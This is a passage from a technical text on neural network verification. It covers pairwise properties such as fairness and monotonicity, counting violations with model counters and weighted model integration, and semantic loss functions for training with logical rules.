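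For example, the accept-or-reject network is monotone in $x_1$ if its output never falls when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ stays the same. To check this, the larger network takes three numbers $a$, $b$ and $x_2$, sends $(\min(a,b), x_2)$ to the first copy and $(\max(a,b), x_2)$ to the second, and outputs $y' - y$. It is still a ReLU network, because $\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$ and the minimum has a similar form. The property holds for $x_1$, because raising $x_1$ does not lower $y$ in any of the four activation patterns. It fails for $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ lowers $y$ when only the first unit is active and raises $y$ when only the second is.

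The copies must share $x_2$ for this to work, but Boetius and Leue's formal definition lets all the other inputs differ between the two copies. Two inputs with the same $x_1$ would then have to produce the same output whatever their $x_2$, so only a network that ignores $x_2$ could pass. Boetius and Leue did not test their construction experimentally, but they note that α,β-CROWN already supports networks of this general shape.

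Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifying properties in VNN-COMP, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several applications of one network as well as several different networks, so a user can state a fairness or monotonicity query directly.

The 2026 competition included two sets of such queries based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The monotonic set had 50 queries on 31 networks, and the isomorphic set had 50 queries on 50 networks. Isomorphic networks have the same layout but can have different weights. Both sets were available only in the new format and allowed about 100 seconds per query on average. Six of the 13 tools entered both.

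These sets were in the competition's extended track, which holds benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track. PyRAT's developers had extended their tool to handle several inputs and networks, using bounds that capture how these relate.

### Hard comparisons and unrealistic pairs

Comparing two inputs can be hard even for a model that is easy to check around one input. Decision-tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, are an example. If every tree has depth 1, and so asks about only one feature, local robustness is easy to check because one can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

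Feature sensitivity is NP-hard even for these trees. Suppose three trees add 3, 5 and 8 to the score, each only when its own feature is on. A fourth tree adds 0.5 if the chosen feature is on and subtracts 0.5 if it is off, and a constant 11 is subtracted from the total. The chosen feature can change the sign of the score only if the other trees add up to exactly 11, which they do with 3 and 8. If the constant were 12, no combination would work. Finding a sign change therefore means solving the subset-sum problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target.

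Another objection, for both trees and neural networks, is that a solver may choose any values in the permitted ranges, so the pair it finds may look nothing like real data. In Biswas and Rajan's example, both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week. A bank could reasonably doubt that such a pair matters for its customers.

A data-aware search, which work on tree ensembles took up in 2026, answers this by keeping the pair close to the data. The same idea works in the two-copy formula. Suppose that in every real record, the two inputs of the accept-or-reject network are within 0.2 of each other. We can add the constraints

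$$|x_1 - x_2| \leq 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad |x_1 - x'_2| \leq 0.2.$$

The original counterexample at $x_1 = 0.7$ used $x_2 = 0$, which is now out of range. But $x_2 = 0.9$ still gives $y = 0.1$ and $x'_2 = 0.7$ gives $y' = -0.1$, so the decision can flip for a plausible pair. It can now flip only when $x_1$ is above 0.65 and at most 0.75, instead of anywhere above 0.5.

The extra constraints make a counterexample more convincing but a proof weaker. If the solver returns UNSAT, the guarantee covers only inputs that resemble the existing data by the user's definition. That may be enough to audit past loan decisions, but it is a poor defence against someone who can enter any values.

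## Counting how many inputs violate a property

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how common a violation is. The solver answers SAT whether a property fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. Around the input $(0.9, 0.5)$, for example, the accept-or-reject network fails the robustness check at both radius 0.2 and radius 0.15. At radius 0.2 it rejects one sixth of the box, because $x_1$ runs from 0.7 to 1 and the network rejects everything up to 0.75. At radius 0.15 it rejects only the inputs whose $x_1$ is exactly 0.75. These form a line with no area, so a random input from the box is accepted with probability 1.

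Quantitative verification measures the share of inputs that violate a property. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. They took one patient and let two of the 22 measurements vary over 33 values each, which gives 1,089 inputs. Both networks fail a yes-or-no check on these inputs, but network A misclassifies 12 of them and network B misclassifies 273.

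The ranking reverses across 11 such regions. On average, network A classifies 90.4 per cent of a region correctly and network B 95.4 per cent. In their worst regions, A gets 42.7 per cent right and B 74.9 per cent. Such a percentage therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

### An encoding that keeps the count

If the inputs can take only finitely many values, we can write the violation as a formula and count its models instead of looking for one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen et al., 2019) does this for binarized networks with a tool called NPAQ. The paper proves that exact counting is #P-hard even for these networks, so NPAQ estimates the count.

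NPAQ first turns each unit into a threshold condition of the form "at least $k$ of these literals are true". It then translates each condition into clauses, the form that SAT solvers and most model counters accept. A compact translation needs auxiliary variables, which can make the count wrong.

For example, the condition $x_1 + x_3 \geq 2$ on two true/false variables has one model, in which both are true. The translation uses a small sorting circuit with two outputs. Output $y_1$ stands for "at least one is true" and $y_2$ for "both are true", and the formula requires $y_2$. To save clauses, the translation leaves $y_1$ free to be true or false, so the formula has two models even though only one pair of inputs satisfies the condition. The duplicate wouldn't affect a yes-or-no query, which depends only on whether a model exists.

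Baluta and colleagues solve the problem by counting only the different values of the original variables, here $x_1$ and $x_3$, which gives 1 again. This projected count is correct if the translation meets two conditions:

- Every model of the original formula extends to at least one model of the translation.
- Every model of the translation, restricted to the original variables, is a model of the original formula.

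They call such a translation equi-witnessable. They also prove that joining equi-witnessable translations with "and" gives a translation that is also equi-witnessable, if the parts don't share auxiliary variables. NPAQ can therefore translate the network unit by unit, and the formula's length grows linearly with the size of the network.

### Halving the models at random

A formula can have far too many models to list, so NPAQ uses an approximate counter called ApproxMC. The counter adds random parity constraints until few enough models remain to list one by one. To build a parity constraint, it picks each variable with probability one half and tosses a coin to decide whether an even or an odd number of the chosen variables must be true. Each model survives with probability one half. If $n$ models remain after $m$ constraints, the estimate is

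$$n \cdot 2^m.$$

Suppose a formula has 50,000 models. Ten constraints should leave about 49 of them. If the solver finds 47 and proves there are no others, the estimate is $47 \times 1{,}024 = 48{,}128$. The counter repeats this with new constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

A parity constraint over a random set of variables tends to split a set of inputs in half, even when the inputs are clustered. Fixing ten of the variables instead would not work as well. The inputs that fool a network near one image share most of their pixels, so fixing a pixel could remove nearly all of them or almost none.

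The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. If the true count is $N$, the estimate $r$ satisfies

$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \leq r \leq (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Baluta and colleagues mostly used $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. For a true count of 1,000, these settings guarantee an estimate between 556 and 1,800 with at least 80 per cent probability. The estimates may well be more accurate than that, since lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 on three formulas changed the counts by less than 10 per cent, though the runs took about 16 times as long.

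### What NPAQ measured

They trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and turned questions about them into 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of the formulas, each within 24 hours.

The robustness experiments used images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels. NPAQ estimated how many ways of flipping a few pixels change the predicted class, on average over 30 test images.

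| Units per hidden layer | Accuracy | Class changes, up to 2 flips | Class changes, exactly 5 flips | Timeouts at 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 22.27% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 27.91% | 0 of 30 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 24.04% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 38.70% | 17 of 30 |

Baluta and colleagues write that the network with one hidden layer has the fewest adversarial inputs and the most accurate network has the most. Their figures support this only at five flips, where more than half of the queries on the most accurate network timed out. At two, three and four flips, the network with layers of 100 and 50 units has the fewest and the one with layers of 50 and 20 units has the most.

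They also tested adversarial training, which adds misleading examples to the training data to make a network more robust. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the ordinary network had fewer adversarial inputs than the adversarially trained one. But the average counts never differed by more than a factor of 1.9. If each count can be off by a factor of 1.8, the guarantee establishes which of two counts is larger only when they differ by a factor of more than 3.24. Flipping up to two of 100 pixels gives 5,051 images, so running the network on all of them would have given exact counts.

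The trojan tests did need a counter or a sample. In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. There were $2^{96}$ possible images with the trigger, too many to try. One network gave the attacker's answer on 77.7 per cent of the test images with the trigger, but on only 0.19 per cent of all possible images with it. Baluta and colleagues conclude that an attack's success on a test set is a poor guide to its success on other images. However, nearly all of the $2^{96}$ images are random specks, so the attack could still work on every image someone would submit.

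The fairness tests covered four networks that predict income from 66 true/false features of the Adult census data. On average, changing a person's sex, race or marital status changed the prediction for about 19 per cent of all possible inputs. The direction of the bias varied between networks. In one, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.13 per cent of inputs and lowered it for 2.07 per cent. In another, it raised the prediction for 5.84 per cent and lowered it for 10.19 per cent. A single counterexample from a tool such as Fairify could not have shown this difference.

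### Counts with proofs

An approximate counter relies on many UNSAT answers, because each time it lists the remaining solutions, the solver has to show that the list is complete. A solver bug could therefore make the count wrong. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Yang, Tan and colleagues built a pipeline that produces a proof for each UNSAT answer and checks it with a formally verified program.

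They also stopped translating units into clauses. Their solver stores each threshold condition directly and counts its true and undecided literals. For "at least 5 of 8 literals are true", it can report a contradiction as soon as four are false. The proof format has its own step for such deductions, which keeps the proofs short.

Yang and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ study. To test yes-or-no answers, they used only the 125 queries with no violation, since a counterexample is easy to check.

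| Task | Time limit | Certified by the new pipeline | Certified by the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that no violation exists | 500 s | 124 of 125 (99%) | 77 of 125 (62%) |
| Counting the violations | 5,000 s | 827 of 960 (86%) | 41 of 960 (4%) |

The earlier counter finished 663 of the 960 counts, but the checker could confirm only 41 of them in time. The certificates have to list a value for every auxiliary variable, and translating a network into clauses creates an enormous number of these variables.

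The proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a unit's output is false, the solver reverses the signs of the unit's literals, but the code that watches those literals kept the old signs, so the solver made wrong deductions. Yang and colleagues say the bug would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

A certified count is still an estimate, because the certificate shows only that the counter ran correctly given its random choices. The tests again used a tolerance of 0.8 and an error probability of 0.2, and the networks are no larger than NPAQ's. About 600 of the 960 queries allow at most two flipped pixels, so each of those also covers only 5,051 images.

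### From counting points to measuring volume

Downing and colleagues extended counting to fixed-point networks with more than one bit per number. Their tool, VerQ2, follows every path through the network's ReLUs and uses the solver Z3 to discard those that no input can take. A second program then counts the inputs that take each remaining path. As the fixed-point numbers become more precise, the share of inputs in a region approaches the region's share of the total volume. For real-valued inputs, we can measure that volume directly.

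Weighted model integration (WMI) does this for formulas that mix true/false variables with linear inequalities. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, define it as

$$\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu} \int_{\mu} w_\mu(\mathbf{x}) \, d\mathbf{x}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the formula and $w$ gives the density of the inputs. Each $\mu$ assigns true or false to every Boolean variable and inequality in $\Delta$, and the sum includes only the assignments that satisfy $\Delta$ and that some input can produce. Each assignment corresponds to a region with flat sides, and $w_\mu$ is the density within it. Without real-valued variables, the integrals disappear and WMI becomes weighted model counting.

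To find the probability that the accept-or-reject network accepts an input, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let $\Delta$ be the network's constraints together with $y > 0$. The density is 1 on the unit square, so each integral is an area. The accepted inputs form one polygon for each of three activation patterns.

| Active units | Corners of the accepted polygon | Area |
|---|---|---|
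| both | $(0.75, 0.25)$, $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(0.75, 0.75)$ | 3/16 |
| only the first | $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0.75, 0.25)$ | 1/16 |
| only the second | $(0.5, 1)$, $(1, 1)$, $(0.75, 0.75)$ | 1/16 |
| neither | none | 0 |

The total is 5/16, so the network accepts about 31 per cent of inputs. If we instead assume that applicants with large values of $x_1$ are more common, say with density $2x_1$, the same polygons have a total weight of 25/48, or about 52 per cent.

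### Turning properties into probabilities

Morettin and colleagues express a property as a condition on the inputs, $\Delta_I$, and a claim about the outputs, $\Delta_O$. The probability that the claim holds when the condition does is

$$P(\Delta_O \mid \Delta_I) = \frac{\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta_I \land \Delta_O, w)}{\mathrm{WMI}(\Delta_I, w)},$$

and the network passes if this is at least some threshold $k$. For local robustness, the condition is that the input lies within the given radius, and the claim is that the class stays the same. At radius 0.2 around $(0.9, 0.5)$, the box has an area of 0.12 and the accepted part an area of 0.10, so the probability is 5/6.

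They add that setting $k = 1$ gives back ordinary verification, but this is not quite true for real-valued inputs. At radius 0.15, the probability is 1, yet the network rejects every input in the box that has $x_1 = 0.75$.

Demographic parity, a measure of group fairness, compares two such probabilities, the acceptance rates of a protected group and of everyone else. Their ratio should be close to 1. Suppose people with $x_2$ below 0.5 form one group and the rest form the other. The accept-or-reject network gives the same decision for $x_2$ and $1 - x_2$, so it accepts 5/16 of each group and the ratio is exactly 1. But changing $x_2$ can flip an individual's decision, so a network can satisfy demographic parity without being fair to individuals.

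For individual fairness and monotonicity, Morettin and colleagues use two copies of the network and measure the share of input pairs that satisfy the property. This differs from the share of inputs that could be part of a violation. In the accept-or-reject network, changing $x_2$ can flip the decision for applicants with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.75, a quarter of all $x_1$ values. But if we draw $x_1$ and two values of $x_2$ at random, the two decisions differ with probability only 1/12.

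*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the input regions where changing the chosen features can shift a tree ensemble's output by more than a set amount. The count has the same kind of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the share of unfair inputs. These bounds tighten as the program runs longer.

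### Learning what the inputs look like

A uniform distribution gives an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week the same weight as any other applicant. Morettin and colleagues can replace it with a distribution learned from data. They use a density estimation tree, which splits the input space into regions with yes-or-no questions and stores each region's probability in a leaf. The tree becomes a set of if-then-else terms in the weight function $w$.

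The experiment used synthetic income data. A network with two hidden layers of eight ReLUs predicted whether someone earns more than $35,000 from their weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage. In one version of the data, women received lower hourly wages. The network did not take sex as an input, but the density estimation tree included it, so WMI could compute the acceptance rate for each sex.

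The network reached an accuracy of 0.9 on both versions. On the biased data, its demographic parity fell sharply as its accuracy rose, since hourly wage carries information about sex. A check for individual fairness would not have detected this, because sex was not one of the network's inputs.

The network trained on unbiased data had a different fault. Predicted income should rise with each of the three inputs, but for one input it failed to rise in about 20 per cent of cases under a uniform distribution. Morettin and colleagues identify this input as hourly wage in their text but as weekly hours in a figure caption. Their condition requires the output to rise strictly, so a tie counts as a failure. By that standard, even the accept-or-reject network fails on 1/12 of random pairs that differ only in $x_1$, because its output stays at $-0.5$ where neither unit is active. Some of the 20 per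 cent may be such ties.

### The cost of exact probabilities

WMI has to find every activation pattern that some input can produce and integrate over the region of inputs that produces it, so it can't stop at the first counterexample as a yes-or-no solver does. Computing the exact volume of even one region is hard when the network has many input variables.

Morettin and colleagues measured the running time on a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether a random input within a given radius has more than a 10 per cent chance of being assigned a different class. They first used bound propagation to fix the phase of as many units as possible, which cut the average time at radius 0.1 from 276 to 71 seconds.

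At radius 0.2, 72 of the 100 points were completely robust. A yes-or-no verifier would have rejected the other 28, but 16 of these had less than a 10 per cent chance of a different class. The last 12 points exceeded the 10 per cent limit and took an average of 84 minutes each. Splitting the problem into parts and stopping as soon as the total passed the limit reduced the average to 46 minutes.

The method works with any model that can be expressed in linear arithmetic. In another test, Morettin and colleagues compared a ReLU network with a random forest, a kind of tree ensemble, that was meant to replace it. For 78 of 100 points, the two models agreed on every input within radius 0.1. But three inputs and 96 ReLUs are far fewer than yes-or-no verifiers can handle, and the researchers expect that images will require approximate integration.

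### When sampling is enough

Running the network on random inputs and reporting the share of violations takes much less computation. About 26,500 samples are enough to estimate any share to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, however many inputs or units the network has. The method also works on the deployed program itself, including its rounding.

Baluta and colleagues object that sampling, like any testing, is weak on rare violations. The objection is sound, although they developed a rival method, NPAQ. If a million samples contain no violation, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about three inputs in a million violate the property. NPAQ's running time hardly depended on the number of violations. A counter can also return zero, which proves that there are no violations.

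Few of NPAQ's published results needed this strength. For a true share of 19 per cent, it guarantees an estimate between 10.6 and 34.2 per cent, with a probability of only 80 per cent. The 26,500 samples would narrow the range to between 18 and 20 per cent in seconds. Even the lowest share in the trojan tests, 0.15 per cent, would produce about 150 hits in 100,000 samples. Downing and colleagues report that VerQ2 outperformed sampling on networks trained on two medical datasets, so counting can still be worthwhile for small fixed-point networks.

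Sampling is better when violations are common or the network is large. Exact or approximate counting is better when violations are very rare but serious and the network is small enough, as with a controller that makes millions of decisions. If an attacker chooses the inputs, a small share of violating inputs offers little protection, so it is again better to check whether any violation exists.

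## Turning a logical rule into a training loss

The counts so far have measured networks with fixed weights. A count can also help set the weights during training, through a penalty called the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*.

### From a rule to a penalty

Suppose a network sorts pictures into three classes, and every picture belongs to exactly one of them. For one picture, its three outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. They add up to more than 1, which is allowed if each comes from its own sigmoid. To compute the semantic loss, we read them as the probabilities of three independent true/false variables and add up the weights of the assignments that obey the rule:

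| Assignment | Weight |
|---|---|
| only the first is true | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| only the second is true | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 |
| only the third is true | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 |

The count is 0.488. The other 0.512 belongs to assignments with no class or several classes. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the count:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\ln \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi; p) = -\ln 0.488 \approx 0.717.$$

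It is 0 when the outputs obey the rule with certainty, and it grows without limit as the count approaches 0.

The gradient has a simple form. Let $A_i$ be the probability that the rule holds if variable $i$ is true, and $B_i$ the probability that it holds if variable $i$ is false. The count equals $p_i A_i + (1 - p_i) B_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sem}}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{B_i - A_i}{\mathrm{WMC}}.$$

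If the first variable is true, the other two must be false, so $A_1 = 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If it is false, exactly one of the others must be true, so $B_1 = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$. The derivative for the first output is $(0.38 - 0.56)/0.488$, or about $-0.37$. For the second and third outputs, it is about $+0.49$ and $+0.53$. Gradient descent therefore raises the first output and lowers the others. Adjusting the outputs directly with a step size of 0.1 would change them to 0.637, 0.251 and 0.147, and raise the count to 0.525. In a real network, gradient descent changes the weights instead, using gradients passed back through the layers.

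The formula contains only the outputs and the rule, so the loss also works on unlabelled pictures. A label is a stricter rule: if we know that the picture belongs to the first class, only the first row of the table counts, and the loss is $-\ln 0.336 \approx 1.09$. This is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no outputs.

The rule alone can't train a classifier, because a network that puts every picture in the first class has a semantic loss of 0. Xu and colleagues therefore add the semantic loss to the ordinary loss on labelled examples, multiplied by a weight $w$:

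$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + w \, L_{\text{sem}}.$$

They also prove that, up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is the only function that satisfies a list of axioms. Under one axiom, making a rule stricter never lowers its loss, so equivalent rules have the same loss. Two others require that the losses of rules with no shared variables add up, and that the loss is the logarithm of a quantity that adds up over mutually exclusive rules. These last two are properties of independent probabilities. The theorem therefore shows what follows from treating the network's outputs as independent probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are independent.

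### The original experiments

The first experiments tested semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples have labels. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each into ten classes. The rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class. Xu and colleagues compared the results with ladder networks, a leading semi-supervised method at the time. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

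| Images | Labels used | Ordinary training | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Digits | 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Clothing | 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 |
| Photographs | 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 | 79.6 |

The digit and clothing results are averages over ten runs, but the photograph result comes from a single run. Xu and colleagues chose the weight $w$ using a validation set of 10,000 images, far more than the 100 labelled training images. However, a weight of 0.005 was best or nearly best on every dataset.

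Most of the gain seems to come from making the network more confident rather than from the logic of the rule. To satisfy the rule on an unlabelled picture, the network has to assign it to one class, which moves the boundaries between classes away from places where pictures are common. An older penalty also does this by lowering the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their uncertainty. With 100 labelled digits, it reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, about nine tenths of the semantic loss's improvement, without a logical formula. When every training image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

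Rules matter more when the outputs together describe one object. In one task, the network received a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections removed and had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points. The rule required the marked connections to form a path between those points. In another task, the network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to rank four others. It had 16 outputs, one for each combination of sushi and position, and the rule required these to form a valid ranking. In both tasks, every training example had a label.

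| Task | Training | Single outputs correct | Answers that obey the rule | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | ordinary | 85.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Grid paths | with semantic loss | 83.1% | 69.9% | 28.5% |
| Sushi rankings | ordinary | 75.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Sushi rankings | with semantic loss | 72.4% | 55.3% | 13.6% |

The accuracy of single outputs is a poor guide here. Only 4 of the 16 outputs are true in a valid ranking, so a network that always answered "false" would get 75 per cent of them right without ever producing a ranking. The ordinary network scored barely higher. With the semantic loss, single outputs were slightly less accurate, but far more of the answers were usable. Picking one of the 24 possible rankings at random would be right about 4 per cent of the time, so the network that scored 13.6 per cent had learned something about people's tastes. Xu and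 colleagues used simple networks for these tasks to show the effect of the loss rather than to set records.

### Choosing between valid answers

A network's output can satisfy a rule while still spreading its probability over several valid answers. In the three-class example, keeping only the assignments that obey the rule and rescaling their weights to add up to 1 gives the three classes probabilities of 0.689, 0.197 and 0.115. The entropy of this distribution is about 0.83, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) adds this entropy to the training loss, so that the network also learns to concentrate its probability on one valid answer.

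Lowering the entropy over all assignments, valid or not, is riskier because the network could do that by pushing all three outputs towards 0, which would make it confident in an answer that breaks the rule.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid and sushi tasks and added a third, which used 10,000 maps in the style of the computer game Warcraft II. The network was given a map of 12 by 12 squares and had to find the path with the lowest total weight from corner to corner.

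| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Semantic loss | With entropy over all assignments | With entropy over valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | obeys the rule | 7.0% | 69.9% | 75.2% | 91.6% |
| Grid paths | correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| Sushi rankings | obeys the rule | 2.7% | 69.8% | 80.2% | 96.0% |
| Sushi rankings | correct | 1.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Warcraft maps | obeys the rule | 56.9% | 67.4% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
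| Warcraft maps | correct | 44.8% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 55.0% |

Their sushi results for the semantic loss alone are higher than the original ones. On the grids, the extra term raised the share of valid paths by almost 22 percentage points but the share of correct ones by less than 2, so nearly all of the additional valid paths were incorrect.

### Generating objects that obey rules

The semantic loss can also be used to train a network that generates objects. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into objects, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish these from real examples. The generator learns to produce objects that the discriminator classifies as real. The generator has trouble learning strict rules, because a small dataset may not reveal them and a noisy one may contain violations that the generator copies. Ahmed and colleagues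 describe constrained adversarial networks, which add the semantic loss to the generator's training.

One such network designed levels for the video game Super Mario Bros., where a pipe consists of several tiles that have to fit together. The share of valid levels rose from 47.6 to 83.2 per cent, while training took about two hours instead of 72 minutes. But the rule had the form "if this tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below must continue it", which a level without pipes satisfies automatically. When the loss had a large weight, pipes began to disappear. The researchers therefore trained without the loss at first and then raised its weight gradually. The finished generator still placed 18 per cent fewer pipe tiles than the ordinary one.

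A harder rule was that a player must be able to get from one end of the level to the other. Writing this as a formula over tiles was infeasible, so the researchers trained another network to predict which tiles a player can reach and applied the loss to its predictions. They then tested the levels with a program that plays the game. For two difficult original levels used as training data, the share of generated levels that were playable rose from 9.8 to 71.6 per cent and from 13.0 to 62.3 per cent. An ordinary GAN combined with an evolutionary search reached 65.9 and 64.2 per cent, but took about 22 minutes per level, while the constrained network took 40 milliseconds.

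In a third experiment, the loss tied four of the generator's input switches to the kinds of atom in a molecule. The molecules scored better on three chemical properties, such as solubility, than those reported for MolGAN, an earlier system. However, the share of valid molecules fell from 97.4 to 96.6 per cent, and only 2.5 per cent of the molecules were unique.

### Fuzzy logic and the wording of a rule

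Fuzzy logic offers a cheaper way to turn a rule into a smooth function. It gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces each connective with arithmetic. A common version uses

$$a \land b = \max(0, a + b - 1), \quad a \lor b = \min(1, a + b), \quad \neg a = 1 - a.$$

Training then pushes the rule's degree of truth towards 1. The trouble is that this degree depends on how someone has written the rule. "Exactly one of $a$ and $b$", also called exclusive or (XOR), has two standard forms:

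$$(a \lor b) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a \land \neg b) \lor (\neg a \land b).$$

The two forms are logically equivalent, but they can have different truth values when $a$ and $b$ are between 0 and 1. When both are 0.5, each bracket has truth 1 in the first form and truth 0 in the second, and so does the whole formula. A network with these outputs would therefore have the lowest possible loss if trained on the first form and the highest if trained on the second.

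| Outputs $a$, $b$ | First form | Second form | Weighted model count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first form equals $1 - |a + b - 1|$, so it is fully true whenever the outputs add up to 1. The second equals $|a - b|$, which reaches 1 only if one output is 1 and the other is 0. The weighted count is the same for both forms because it depends only on which assignments satisfy the rule.

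Another version of fuzzy logic multiplies the truth values for "and" and uses $a + b - ab$ for "or". This brings the values of the two forms closer together, but they still differ. When both outputs are 0.5, the first form gives 0.5625 and the second gives 0.4375. Neither is the correct value of 0.5, because the two brackets share variables.

Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy losses on the digit images with two encodings of "exactly one" and got no useful training signal from either. This is weak evidence against fuzzy losses, because both encodings have problems. The first, as printed for three variables, requires exactly two to be true. The second is a list of clauses like the first XOR form. Under the operators above, it is fully true whenever the outputs add up to 1, as softmax outputs always do.

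Ahmed and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the product version. The task was to find entities in a sentence and the relation between them, with rules about which types of entity each relation can connect. On a collection of general texts, the semantic loss did better with every number of labels they tried. With 15 labelled examples per relation, it scored 27.4 out of 100, against 21.8 for the fuzzy loss and 15.1 for training without rules. On scientific texts, their figures put the fuzzy loss slightly ahead with 3 and with 15 examples per relation, although they claim a consistent advantage for the semantic loss. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

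A fuzzy loss is computed in one pass through the formula, with a single operation for each connective, so the computing time grows only with the length of the rule. An exact weighted count can take exponential time in the worst case, although compiling the rule into a circuit often avoids this. For a long rule where compilation doesn't help, a fuzzy loss may be the only practical choice, but it is then worth checking how the rule's wording affects the loss.

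### What independence rules out

Under the rule "exactly one", two outputs of 0.5 have a weighted count of 0.5, and so a semantic loss of 0.693. The loss is above 0 because the outputs are treated as independent, which gives a probability of 0.25 to each of "only the first", "only the second", "both" and "neither". Someone who knows that exactly one of two statements is true, but has no idea which, would instead give 0.5 to "only the first" and 0.5 to "only the second". Independent outputs can't represent that belief, so the loss reaches 0 only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

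The loss therefore pushes the outputs towards certainty even without evidence. With outputs $a$ and $b$, the count is $a + b - 2ab$. At $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, its derivative with respect to $b$ is $1 - 2a = -0.2$, so training lowers $b$. Once $b$ is below 0.5, training also raises $a$, and the outputs move towards 1 and 0. If $a$ had started at 0.4, they would have moved towards 0 and 1. Without labels, a small difference in the network's random starting weights can determine which answer the network gives.

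*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is general. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with logic. The paper's example is a traffic light whose red and green lights can't both be on. With independent outputs, the count is $1 - p(\text{red}) \, p(\text{green})$, which equals 1 only if one of the probabilities is 0. The network therefore has to rule out one of the lights, even though the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

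Their main theorem uses implicants. An implicant fixes the values of some variables so that the rule holds whatever values the others take. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. When the outputs are independent, the semantic loss is 0 exactly when the outputs fixed at 0 or 1 form an implicant. Every implicant of "exactly one of three" fixes all three variables, so the loss for that rule is 0 only if every output is 0 or 1.

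They also prove that, as a function of independent outputs, the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) only if the rule amounts to a list of fixed values, such as "A and not B". For other rules, the best solutions may even be separated by worse ones. Under "exactly one of two", a network moving from the outputs (1, 0) to (0, 1) has to pass through a point where the two outputs are equal. The weighted model count is at most 0.5 there, so the loss must rise to at least 0.693. These results concern the network's outputs rather than its weights, so they don't prove that a large network will get stuck.

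In a small experiment on the traffic light, van Krieken and colleagues removed the independence assumption by giving each of the four combinations of lights its own probability. The model could then have stayed undecided between the three legal combinations, but training still tended to favour one of them. Adding a term that raises the entropy counteracted this tendency. Confidence is a fault only when the data leave the answer open. Ahmed and colleagues improved their results by lowering the entropy, which makes sense because each map or ranking in their tasks had one labelled answer.

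### Replies to the criticism

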